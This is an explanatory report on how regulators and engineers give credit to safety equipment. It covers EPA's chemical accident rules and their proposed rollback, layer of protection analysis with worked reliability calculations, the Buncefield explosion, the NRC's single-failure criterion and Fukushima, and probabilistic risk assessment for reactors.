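In March 2024, EPA announced amendments for all 11,740 plants under the program, with the strictest new duties for a smaller group. Refineries and chemical manufacturers in Program 3 must analyse safer technologies, and some must adopt at least one practicable passive measure. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), they can instead adopt a combination of active or procedural measures that is similarly protective, which makes this requirement more flexible than the worst-case rule.

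The amendments also address the reliability of active safeguards by requiring backup power for equipment that detects releases and, in some cases, outside audits. Owners have until 10 May 2027 to comply with these provisions.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February 2026, would withdraw much of this. It would remove the duty to adopt a measure and require the safer-technology analysis only for new Program 3 processes. It would also either abolish the new audit requirements or limit them to plants with two reportable accidents in five years. None of the main changes that National Law Review lists would alter which safeguards count in the worst case.

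EPA argues that the earlier rules were working. According to EPA figures reported in Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, reportable accidents fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. This drop came before the 2024 amendments, so it is fair evidence that accidents can become rarer without them. It doesn't show how many of the 81 accidents in 2023 an extra safeguard would have prevented.

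In 2024, EPA had argued the opposite, based on a single accident, the 2019 explosion at the TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, which forced 50,000 people to evacuate. EPA claimed only that the new requirements "may have mitigated or prevented" it.

*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), an August note from the law firm Spencer Fane, predicted a final rule before the end of the year. None had appeared by early December. If EPA finalises the proposal before 10 May 2027, the change will remove the duty to add a safeguard before any owner has had to comply with it.

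## Numerical credit for protective devices in process plants

EPA gives a scrubber no credit in the worst case, however rarely it fails. Engineers who design process plants instead estimate how often an active safeguard will fail and give it credit accordingly. Their usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which treats each safeguard as a layer that stops a certain share of accidents. The result determines how reliable the plant's automatic shutdown equipment has to be, so a company spends less on that equipment for each other layer it can count.

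### From accident frequency to required reliability

The analysis compares how often an accident would happen without safeguards to how often the company or its regulator would tolerate it. *SIS Design Basis Report Methodology* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Kenexis, derives the required risk reduction from these two frequencies.

Suppose a pipeline fills a petrol tank, and the normal level control fails about once in ten years, letting the tank overflow. Suppose also that one overflow in ten leads to an explosion, because in windy weather the vapour disperses. Without safeguards, the explosion frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year. If the company tolerates one explosion in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year, the gap is

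0.01 / 0.00001 = 1,000.

The safeguards together must therefore cut the frequency by a factor of 1,000. The contribution of each depends on its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when called on. A safeguard with a PFD of 0.1 lets one accident in ten through, which cuts the frequency by a factor of 10. LOPA multiplies these probabilities:

accident frequency = frequency of the initial failure × chance of the necessary conditions × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

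Engineers usually work in factors of ten, as the French do with their confidence levels. In the example, a second gauge sounds an alarm when the tank is nearly full, and a worker can then stop the flow. If engineers credit this layer with a factor of 10, an automatic shut-off has to supply the remaining factor of 100, so its PFD can't exceed 0.01. Without the alarm, the limit would be 0.001. A full analysis repeats the calculation for every other initial failure, such as a worker sending petrol to the wrong tank, and adds up the results.

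The shut-off is a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when normal control fails. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industry, sorts them by safety integrity level (SIL):

| Level | PFD | Factor by which it cuts the accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
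| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

There is a fourth level, but process plants rarely use it. The tank in the example is on the boundary between the first two levels, so in practice the company would order a SIL 2 system. A higher level also requires more rigorous design, maintenance and testing.

The required level depends heavily on the tolerable frequency, which is partly a policy choice. Under the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), joint guidance from British regulators and industry, an accident that could kill two to ten people is broadly acceptable if it happens less than once in a million years. If it happens more often than that, but less than once in 10,000 years, it is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The target in the example is within this band,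 and aiming for once in a million years instead would require ten times more risk reduction.

### Which safeguards count, and the caps on them

GE's *LOPA workflow*, a software manual, lists four requirements that it attributes to IEC 61511: a layer must be specific, independent, dependable and auditable.

A layer is specific if it can stop the accident in question by itself. It has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, so an alarm gets no credit unless someone can respond and has a working valve to close. Primatech, another consultancy, notes that the same safeguard may qualify for one accident but not another. For example, a dike around a petrol tank can keep fuel out of the groundwater, but it doesn't stop a cloud of vapour from forming.

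A layer is independent if it shares no sensor, valve or worker with another layer or with the failure that starts the accident. In the simplest version of LOPA, one shared part disqualifies a layer. A more detailed version allows some sharing if the company analyses how each part could fail. A layer is dependable if it works often enough to justify its PFD, and auditable if tests and records can show that it still does.

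When the control system that runs the plant from day to day counts as a protective layer, the analyst can credit it with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. The same limit applies to a worker's response to an alarm from that system, and to automatic trips that don't comply with IEC 61511. If a control system failure starts the accident, the analyst must assume a rate of at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years.

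These caps apply even if a plant's records suggest better performance. The Process Safety Leadership Group explains that companies may modify an ordinary control system without the strict review they give to safety equipment, so past performance is a poor guide to future performance. IEC 61511 also limits such a system to two roles in one accident scenario, according to Kenexis.

Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety* shows how much the total risk reduction depends on keeping protective layers separate. Five separate layers that each cut the accident frequency by a factor of 10 would together cut it by a factor of 100,000. If one control system performs all of them except the mechanical protection, the total reduction is only a factor of 100.

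These caps do not apply to mechanical devices such as relief valves, which open when the pressure gets too high. In its book on LOPA, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses a PFD of 0.01 for relief valves, assuming that the owner designs and inspects them properly. Published values range from 0.1 to 0.00001.

### How testing sets the credit

A shut-off valve may not move for years, so it can seize without anyone noticing. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. If a valve has λ such failures a year on average and the owner tests it every τ years, its average PFD is roughly

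PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

The failure is about equally likely at any time between two tests, so a valve that fails stays broken for half the interval, on average, before anyone finds out. *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) describes the average PFD as the mean share of the test interval during which the equipment is not working.

A valve with 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01 if the owner tests it every year. Testing the same valve only every five years raises the PFD to 0.05 and reduces the credit from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. If the valve is the only weak part of the shut-off, the explosion frequency at the petrol tank would rise from once in 100,000 years to once in 20,000 years.

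Even a yearly test would not be enough for that tank, because the shut-off also needs a sensor and a controller, whose PFDs add to the valve's. Testing the valve every six months would lower its PFD to 0.005 and leave 0.005 for the sensor and controller.

The chance that the valve has failed rises between tests. Just before a five-yearly test, it is close to 10%, twice the average. The formula also assumes that every test finds every failure and leaves the valve in working order.

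### Two valves with a shared weakness

Suppose the company installs two of these valves in the same pipe and tests both yearly. Either can stop the petrol, so it keeps flowing only if both fail. Multiplying their PFDs gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is too low because dirt in the pipe or a fitter's repeated mistake could disable both valves.

The beta factor (β) is the share of failures that hit all copies together. It splits the joint PFD into a shared part and an independent part:

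joint PFD ≈ β × PFD + ((1 − β) × PFD)²

With a beta of 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.00008, or about 0.0011. The result is roughly ten times the figure from simple multiplication, and more than 90% of it comes from shared failures.

In this simple model, a third identical valve would earn almost no extra credit because it would leave the shared 0.001 unchanged. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* adds a correction factor to the shared part to account for the number of copies. The owner can reduce the shared part by testing more often, or reduce beta by using different makes of valve or different maintenance teams.

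### The overflow at Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had several protections against overfilling. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. A gauge showed the tank's level in the control room and triggered alarms at three different heights. A separate high-level switch above those heights was supposed to close the valves and sound a final alarm.

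The gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning. The tank kept filling, but all three alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. The switch didn't work either, and petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00, injuring over 40 people.

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, traces the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The padlock was needed to hold the switch's test lever in the working position. The installers seem to have thought it was only meant to prevent tampering and didn't fit it, so a test could leave the switch disabled. An analyst who relied on the test records would have given credit to a switch that the tests had disabled.

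The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Not every fault would cause an overflow, but this rate is hundreds of times higher than the one failure in 11 years that an analyst using LOPA could have assumed. The Competent Authority found that supervisors hadn't entered these faults in the defect log and that the operations manager didn't know how often they happened.

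Someone who counted the three alarms and the switch as four layers, each with a factor of 10, would have got a total of 10,000. The independence test would have excluded the alarms, since an alarm can't protect against the failure of the gauge that triggers it, and left a factor of 10 for the switch. Even that would have been too much credit, because the switch was disabled.

The same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers failed to notice that neither was reliable. A search for shared sensors and valves would have missed this link, because no common part explains both failures. The neglected protections at Bhopal were linked in a similar way.

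The retaining walls around the tanks, a passive safeguard, also failed. They leaked at the joints, and fuel and firefighting liquids reached the groundwater. The operator had claimed in its safety report that the walls complied with industry codes. According to the Competent Authority, a review of their detailed design would have shown that they didn't, and staff had already seen leaks.

### How well the assumed numbers match experience

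The best field evidence concerns the beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It estimated a beta of 12% for shutdown valves, compared with 5% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. Its estimates for other equipment ranged from 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the handbook.

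For the two valves above, a beta of 5% gives a joint PFD of about 0.0006, and 12% gives about 0.0013. Using the handbook's 5% would have given the pair about twice as much credit as the field estimate of 12% supports. Earlier values generally came from expert judgement and the nuclear industry, so the new ones are better evidence for oil and gas, though they still depend on the reviewers' judgement of which failures shared a cause. The results also varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. An average beta may therefore be badly wrong for a particular plant. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated its beta values and draws on much more operating experience.

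The failure rate λ can be wrong too. Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, notes that designers have to start from generic data that may not fit new equipment, and proposes correcting the PFD as experience accumulates. Suppose a company has 50 valves and expects 0.02 × 50 = 1 hidden failure a year, but finds three in a year of tests. The apparent rate is 0.06, so the company would have to test every four months to keep the PFD at 0.01. Three failures are too few to establish the rate precisely, but they are a good reason to test more often until the company has more data.

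Many errors come from the way companies apply the method. After Buncefield, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that fuel storage companies had submitted to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Most analysts took a PFD of 0.1 from IEC 61511 for gauges and for workers' responses, with no evidence from the site. Many studies counted layers that seemed to share a level sensor or controller, and several claimed more credit than the caps allow. Only one tested how much its result depended on an assumption.

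One company multiplied its estimated accident frequency by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together made the estimate ten times lower. According to Chambers and colleagues, it should not have taken credit for either. They also thought that some of the company's other figures were too cautious, and considered its plan to add a SIL 2 system reasonable. Eleven of the 15 studies they reviewed recommended new or better automatic protection, so even a flawed analysis could lead a company to better protection.

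### Legal standing in the EU and the US

Neither Seveso III nor the main American chemical accident rules requires LOPA, but a European operator can use it in a safety report to show that equipment is reliable enough. The technical standard IEC 61511 includes guidance on choosing a SIL. The British edition of that guidance, BSI's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003), puts LOPA in an informative annex alongside other methods.

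National regulators can give the method more weight. Ramsden (2010) writes in *Buncefield Process Safety Report* that British regulators expected fuel sites to adopt the 2009 guidance where appropriate and practicable. Norway, which is outside the EU, legally requires its petroleum industry to ensure "sufficient independence between barriers", but Hauge and colleagues cite no numerical limit in the rule.

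In the United States, the federal workplace standard for hazardous processes doesn't include LOPA in its list of hazard analysis methods, but it allows equivalent methods. It also requires equipment to comply with recognised good engineering practice, and the workplace safety agency OSHA has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of this. A company can therefore use LOPA to justify its equipment, but it can't use a low PFD to move a plant into EPA's Program 1.

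The US Department of Energy (DOE) has its own standard for nuclear sites other than reactors, *Design of Safety Significant Safety Instrumented Systems* (2011). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at these sites, had raised concerns about a waste treatment plant at Hanford in Washington State. It objected that DOE gave too little direction on using the process industry's standard. The Board's main concern was the layers that determine how reliable a safety system must be.

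In its answers to questions about the standard, DOE (2015) lets a site count an ordinary control system as at most one layer, however many safety systems are involved. The site must also keep that layer in a maintenance and surveillance programme and set a formal operating limit that restricts what the site may do while the layer is out of service.

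## Which safety systems a nuclear applicant may count in the accident analysis

In the NRC's main accident analysis for reactors, an applicant counts a safety system in full or not at all, whereas a process engineer using LOPA gives a safeguard more credit the less often it fails. A low failure rate can't make up for a missing qualification. The applicant must also show that the plant would stay safe if one of the counted components failed.

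### The levels of defense in depth

The International Atomic Energy Agency divides defense in depth, the principle of protecting a plant with several independent layers, into five levels:

1. Careful design, construction and operation prevent faults.
2. Control systems and operators correct abnormal conditions before they become accidents.
3. Safety systems keep an accident within the limits the plant was designed for.
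4. Further equipment and procedures limit the damage if the core begins to melt.
5. Emergency services protect people nearby if radioactive material escapes.

The accident analysis in a licence application mostly tests the third level. It covers design-basis accidents, postulated accidents that the applicant must show the reactor can withstand under prescribed assumptions. Many of them threaten the cooling of the core, which is still needed after the chain reaction stops because the fuel keeps producing heat. A reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts still produces about 200 megawatts immediately after shutdown and about 40 an hour later.

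### An analysis step by step

A company applying to build a reactor cooled by pressurised water has to analyse, among other accidents, the complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. Under the traditional rules, it can't leave this accident out by arguing that such pipes almost never break.

The analyst then assumes that one component of the safety systems also fails. The analyst repeats the calculation with a different failed component each time, such as a pump, a valve or a diesel generator, to find the worst case. A failed generator is often the worst case because it stops every pump that depends on it.

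For many accidents, the analyst must also assume that the site loses its connection to the grid. The emergency pumps then cannot run until a diesel generator starts, and the fuel heats up in the meantime. Reviewers who follow the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* examine whether the site would have enough power to handle a design-basis event after losing both the grid and one component of its own supply.

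The analyst may count only "safety-related" equipment towards cooling the core. Under these assumptions, the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 1,204°C (2,200°F). There are also limits on cladding oxidation and on the radiation dose at the site boundary.

Suppose the calculation gives 1,230°C with the safety-related pumps alone, and 1,100°C if it also includes a pump without that status. The company fails the test because only the first result counts. It could install a larger safety-related pump, upgrade the other pump to safety-related status or reduce the reactor's power, and each option costs money.

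### Active and passive failures

The single-failure criterion is in Appendix A to Part 50, the main American rules for licensing reactors. The text on eCFR defines a single failure as an occurrence that causes "the loss of capability of a component to perform its intended safety functions". If one occurrence disables several components, their loss counts as a single failure. For example, if a short circuit stops two pumps, the plant must be able to cope without both.

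A backup may work differently from the system it replaces. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 505th Meeting* (2003), a transcript from the agency's panel of expert advisers, discusses a boiling water reactor with only one system for pumping water into the core at high pressure. If that system fails, the plant can release steam until the pressure is low enough for other pumps to take over.

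A pump that doesn't start is an active failure, and a leaking pipe is a passive one. Designers of electrical systems must assume either kind. Appendix A doesn't specify when designers of systems that carry water or other fluids must assume a passive failure. The copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, still didn't specify this in August 2026, 55 years after the first version.

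Engineers have filled the gap with their own standards, such as the American Nuclear Society's *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems* (1981). Designers usually assume an active failure during the first 24 hours after an accident, and either an active failure or a limited leak after that. They can therefore rely on pipes more than on pumps in the first day, much as EPA lets owners count dikes but not scrubbers in the worst-case scenario.

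IEEE 379, the electrical engineers' standard that the committee was discussing in 2003, is stricter about hidden faults. If no test could reveal a fault, the designer must assume that it is already present and that the single failure occurs as well. This gives companies a reason to choose equipment they can test.

### What makes equipment safety-related

Equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it in a design-basis event to keep the cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down safely or limit the release of radiation. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, such equipment currently receives special treatment, including quality assurance, qualification for accident conditions and compliance with industry codes.

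Quality assurance covers design, manufacture, construction and testing. For a pump, the company must be able to trace the materials, show that someone other than the designer checked the design, and produce the test records. Qualification shows that electrical equipment would work in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. A manufacturer typically ages a sample artificially, exposes it to a simulated accident and checks that it still works.

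Testing continues after the plant opens. The operating licence sets intervals for tests and limits how long a cooling system may be out of service. If repairs take longer than that, the operator usually has to shut the reactor down.

An applicant may get no credit even for equipment that runs every day. A pressurised water reactor's main feedwater pumps run whenever the plant produces power, but the applicant can't rely on them to meet the limits because they usually stop if the grid fails, and the owner may have no evidence that they would survive an earthquake. The applicant also can't count a new pump from an ordinary supplier, even if it is as good as the safety-related model, because the reviewer has no records to check.

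The drawback is that a company gets no credit in this analysis for cheap equipment that would help in most real accidents. NRC staff faced a related problem with measures that the industry had adopted voluntarily, such as guidelines for managing a damaged core. Satorius proposed in *NRC Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1* that the agency specify when it may credit such measures and how closely it should oversee them. Staff would also review some existing measures, and the review could lead to binding requirements if companies had not kept them up.

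### When operators' actions count

Part 50 sets no general minimum time before an applicant may count operator actions. American reviewers have traditionally been reluctant to count any in the first 10 to 20 minutes of an accident, and many European designs assume none for the first 30 minutes. For later actions, the applicant must show that operators would get a clear signal, have a written procedure, be able to reach the controls and have time to spare.

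Suppose the emergency pumps draw water from a tank that runs dry after 40 minutes. Before then, operators have to switch the pumps to the water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building. An alarm sounds after 25 minutes, and crews in a simulator need 12 minutes to respond. That leaves three minutes, which a reviewer could reasonably reject as too little. The company would then have to automate the switch or install a larger tank.

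Operators can also defeat a safeguard that works. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they misjudged how much water was in the cooling circuit and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. About half the core melted. The French rules and LOPA allow for human error by limiting the credit for an emergency response to a factor of about ten, while the NRC's analysis gives full credit to an action that passes review.

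### Two large trains or three smaller ones

A train is a complete set of pumps, valves and power supplies that can work independently of other trains. Suppose the company can choose either two trains that each provide all the cooling required or three that each provide half. Each train has a 1% chance of failing when needed.

| | Two full-capacity trains | Three half-capacity trains |
|---|---|---|
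| Installed capacity | 200% | 150% |
| Capacity after one failure | 100% | 100% |
| Capacity after two failures | 0% | 50% |
| Chance of too little cooling, independent failures | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Chance of too little cooling, 10% of failures shared | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |

Both designs meet the single-failure criterion. If the trains fail independently, the three smaller trains are about three times as likely to provide too little cooling, because any two failures are enough (3 × 0.01² = 0.0003). The last row uses the process industry's beta factor, which assumes that all trains fail together in 10% of cases. Shared failures then account for most of the risk in both designs, so the choice between them has little effect on it.

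The result can depend on which pipe breaks. If one train pumps its water into the broken pipe, that water runs out through the break. One further failure then leaves the first design with no cooling and the second with half of what it needs, so both fail the test. Partly for this reason, the European Pressurised Reactor has four trains. It can lose one to the break, one to the single failure and one to maintenance, and still have one left.

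### Multiple failures and unequal risks

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005) says that searching for the worst single failure has exposed weaknesses and generally produced robust designs. But it also says the search has not always made systems reliable enough, because duplicate equipment may not help against common-cause failures, several independent failures or repeated human errors. Stephen Rosen, a member of the committee, made a similar point in 2003: "There is almost never a significant event with just one thing happening."

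The criterion also requires the same redundancy for common and rare events. Suppose a plant loses its normal water supply once in ten years, and its largest pipe breaks once in 100,000 years. If the two-train system, with a failure chance of 0.0011, is needed in both events, cooling fails after a loss of supply about once in 9,000 years and after a pipe break about once in 90 million years. A third train of a different design would prevent far more cooling failures after a loss of supply than after a pipe break, but the criterion doesn't require one for either event.

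NRC staff found a similar imbalance in their models of real plants. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the effect of redundancy on the frequency of core damage differed by a factor of about 100 between systems. Removing some redundancy greatly increased the risk in some cases and made almost no difference in others.

### Failure to shut down and loss of all power

In February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey received an automatic signal to shut down. Opening either of two circuit breakers would have cut the power that held the control rods out of the core. Neither opened, largely because of poor maintenance, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The design met the single-failure criterion, but the same weakness could disable both breakers.

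The following year, the NRC issued a rule on failure to shut down. Among other things, it required pressurised water reactors to have equipment, separate from the normal shutdown system, that starts the backup water supply and stops the turbine. A 1988 rule covered station blackout, in which a plant loses both grid power and its emergency generators. Operators had to show that each plant could withstand a blackout for a specified time, usually four or eight hours.

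The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan lasted much longer. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The owner had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. Much of the electrical equipment was low in the buildings, and only one generator, which served Unit 6, kept supplying power. The cores of three reactors melted, and the site had no grid power for more than a week.

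In practice, designers treat floods separately from single failures, although the American definition might seem to cover the one wave that disabled all this equipment. They protect equipment against a flood of a specified height, then analyse single failures as if that protection works. If the water rises higher, a spare generator in the same basement is almost useless. Japan's safety guide had also allowed designers to ignore a long loss of all alternating current, on the grounds that workers would soon restore the supply.

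In 2012, the NRC ordered American nuclear plant operators to prepare for a long loss of power after an extreme natural event. The operators bought portable pumps and generators and stored them so that one flood or earthquake would be unlikely to destroy them all. This equipment doesn't need full safety-related status. The NRC says its experience with blackouts and failures to shut down shows that it can regulate such events adequately without imposing all the requirements it applies to design-basis events.

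This gives equipment a second way to count, with less demanding proof, but only for events that regulations specifically cover. A task force that the NRC set up after Fukushima called the result a "patchwork". Satorius proposed putting these events into a defined category with consistent standards for future rules, though he wrote that the change wasn't needed to keep reactors safe. When the NRC proposed its 2026 rule, Part 50 still had no general definition of a beyond-design-basis event.

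### The same software in every channel

A digital protection system may have four channels that each measure conditions in the reactor, with two needed to trigger a shutdown. If each channel independently fails once in 100 demands, the chance that three or more fail together and prevent a shutdown is about 4 × 0.01³, or 4 in a million. A software error that disables all four channels once in 10,000 demands is 25 times more likely, and adding a fifth channel with the same software would not reduce that risk.

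At the committee's 2003 meeting, Dana Powers asked whether a flawed software requirement would count as a single failure. The chairman of the working group behind IEEE 379 said it would, but George Apostolakis, another committee member, thought it would count only if the error affected one component. An NRC official explained that a plant with identical software in all four channels needs a different way to perform the same basic function, one that the same error can't disable.

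The NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary* treats a digital design defect as beyond the design basis. The applicant still has to analyze each accident with the digital system failing to respond, but may use realistic assumptions and doesn't have to add a loss of the grid to another accident. For the failure of a single component, the analysis uses conservative assumptions and includes the loss of the grid.

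The lighter test is questionable if shared software errors are more likely than the combinations of failures that get the stricter test. But nobody has good figures for how often such errors occur. In *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps*, Azarm and Khericha (2020) found little or no data on common-cause failures in digital controls. They therefore recommend that, before estimating a probability, a design be checked against the NRC's requirements for diversity and defense in depth, which they consider the best protection against such failures.

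### The alternatives that NRC staff examined in 2005

In 2005, NRC staff compared the existing practice of changing the single-failure requirements case by case with three alternatives:

1. Use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of accident frequencies and equipment failures, to choose which combinations of failures to analyse. The owner could drop rare ones if their combined frequency was small, but might have to add others.
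2. Reduce the redundancy required of safety-related equipment that has little effect on safety.
3. Set a reliability target for each safety function, with more redundancy and diversity for frequent events and less for rare ones.

The third option addresses both weaknesses of the criterion most directly, because it accounts for how often an event occurs and for shared failures. But compliance would be harder to check. An inspector can easily see whether a plant has two pumps, but one more failed pump doesn't prove that the owner has missed a reliability target. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that the NRC would have to define what counts as noncompliance.

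The committee agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose. It wanted the NRC to ask companies and other stakeholders whether the benefits would justify the work. In 2006, the NRC added the effort to its plans for a new set of reactor rules, Part 53. It adopted Part 53 in a different form in March 2026, as an optional route to a licence.

### The revision under Executive Order 14300

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The agency's July 2026 proposal would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events in Part 50, and draft guidance would sort them by frequency. The definitions would be mandatory for applications filed after a transition period and optional for existing plants. Applicants could use less conservative assumptions for rarer events and ignore some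 events that no specific rule covers.

The proposed guidance resembles the staff's first alternative from 2005, but that alternative used the frequency of a whole accident, including the failures of safety systems. The new guidance would use the frequency of the initial event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of the grid, so it wouldn't require a full risk model. This would reduce the effort spent on very rare pipe breaks. But it wouldn't identify a common event that becomes dangerous because several safety systems fail together, so the NRC would keep the specific rules on blackout and failure to shut down, which would still be necessary.

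The proposal would also allow applicants to depart from the design criteria in Appendix A without a formal exemption. Several of those criteria require protection against a single failure, so an applicant could presumably try to justify a different approach. New quality assurance rules would let some companies match their checks to a component's importance for safety. Applicants could still count only safety-related features in calculations that assume a large release of radioactive material from the fuel.

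Such flexibility makes the regulator's judgement more important. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the NRC and quotes commissioner Bradley Crowell describing those who had left as "very senior, most experienced folks". The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the NRC also narrowed the advisory committee's role in November.

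The public could comment on the proposal until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In July, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said he expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal was still not final in early December.

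## Probabilistic credit for nuclear safety features

The design-basis analysis gives full credit to a safety-related pump and none to a portable pump, even if the portable pump would work most of the time. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the frequency of accidents with the chances that equipment and people will fail, so both pumps get credit according to how often they would work. Owners of American reactors use PRAs to ask the NRC for lighter requirements, and since April 2026 a company can base much of a licence application on one.

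Engineers call the traditional approach deterministic. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) defines this as assessing safety without considering how probable or frequent an event is. The NRC's proposed rule *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) describes a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as an extension of that approach. A PRA covers a much wider range of starting events and allows for several failures at once, whereas the single-failure criterion assumes only one.

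### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard that could stop the accident. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years. It has two emergency cooling trains, either of which is enough, and a portable pump that workers can connect if both trains fail. Each train fails 1% of the time, 5% of those failures hit both trains together, and the portable pump fails 30% of the time. The tree then has three paths:

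| After the loss of normal cooling | Times in a million years |
|---|---|
| At least one train works | 9,994 |
| Both trains fail, but the portable pump works | 4.1 |
| Both trains and the portable pump fail, and the core is damaged | 1.8 |

The chances at each branch come from fault trees, which start with a failure and work back to its causes. A train fails if its pump doesn't start, its valve sticks or its power supply fails. If those chances are 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.3%, they add up to about 1%. Allowing for shared failures with the beta factor, the chance that both trains fail is

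0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059.

Without the portable pump, core damage therefore has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.00059, or about 5.9 in a million per year. Treating the trains as independent would give 1 in a million. The pump cuts the correct figure to 0.3 × 5.9, or about 1.8 in a million.

The pump's 30% failure probability comes from its own fault tree. For example, the pump might break down 10% of the time, and the crew might fail to connect it in time in 22% of the remaining cases. Either figure could be much higher in a real accident than in a drill, because whatever disabled both trains may also have blocked the road from the pump's storage shed.

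The software lists the combinations of failures, called cut sets, that lead to core damage and adds up their frequencies. In this example, shared failures account for about 85% of the total, so a better valve in one train would barely reduce it. A full PRA repeats this for dozens of starting events and can produce thousands of cut sets.

### Core damage and early release

The total for all starting events is the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. The large early release frequency (LERF) counts only those in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect the people nearby. If the containment building failed early in 10% of core damage accidents, the example would add 0.18 in a million to the plant's LERF.

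The NRC uses core damage frequency (CDF) as a proxy for the risk that someone living near a reactor will die of cancer years after an accident, and large early release frequency (LERF) as a proxy for the risk that they will die soon after it. Its safety goals, adopted in 1986, set the acceptable risk from a reactor at 0.1% of the other risks people face.

Even a small risk at each reactor adds up across a fleet. The United States has about 95 operating reactors, so a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 10,000 per year at each would mean roughly one damaged core every century.

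### The bands in Regulatory Guide 1.174

An owner who wants to change the conditions on which a plant's licence depends can follow Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The NRC issued the first version in 1998. The guide is optional and applies to reactors cooled by ordinary water. A change should meet five principles:

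1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The owner monitors its effects.

For the fourth principle, the NRC sorts changes into bands by how much they raise the two frequencies. The table gives them in accidents per million reactor-years:

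| Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the total CDF is below 100 and the total LERF below 10 |
| Above 10 | Above 1 | Would not normally consider it |

Removing the portable pump raises the CDF from 1.8 to 5.9 in a million, an increase of about 4.1. This increase is in the middle band, so the owner would have to show that the plant's total CDF is below 100 in a million. If containment fails early in 10% of accidents, LERF rises by 0.41 in a million, which is also in the middle band.

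If the analyst had treated the trains as independent, removing the pump would have added only 0.7 in a million, and the change would have fallen in the lowest band. It would belong there only if the shared part of the failures were below about 0.5%, a tenth of the assumed figure. A modest error about common causes can therefore let an owner skip calculating the plant's total risk.

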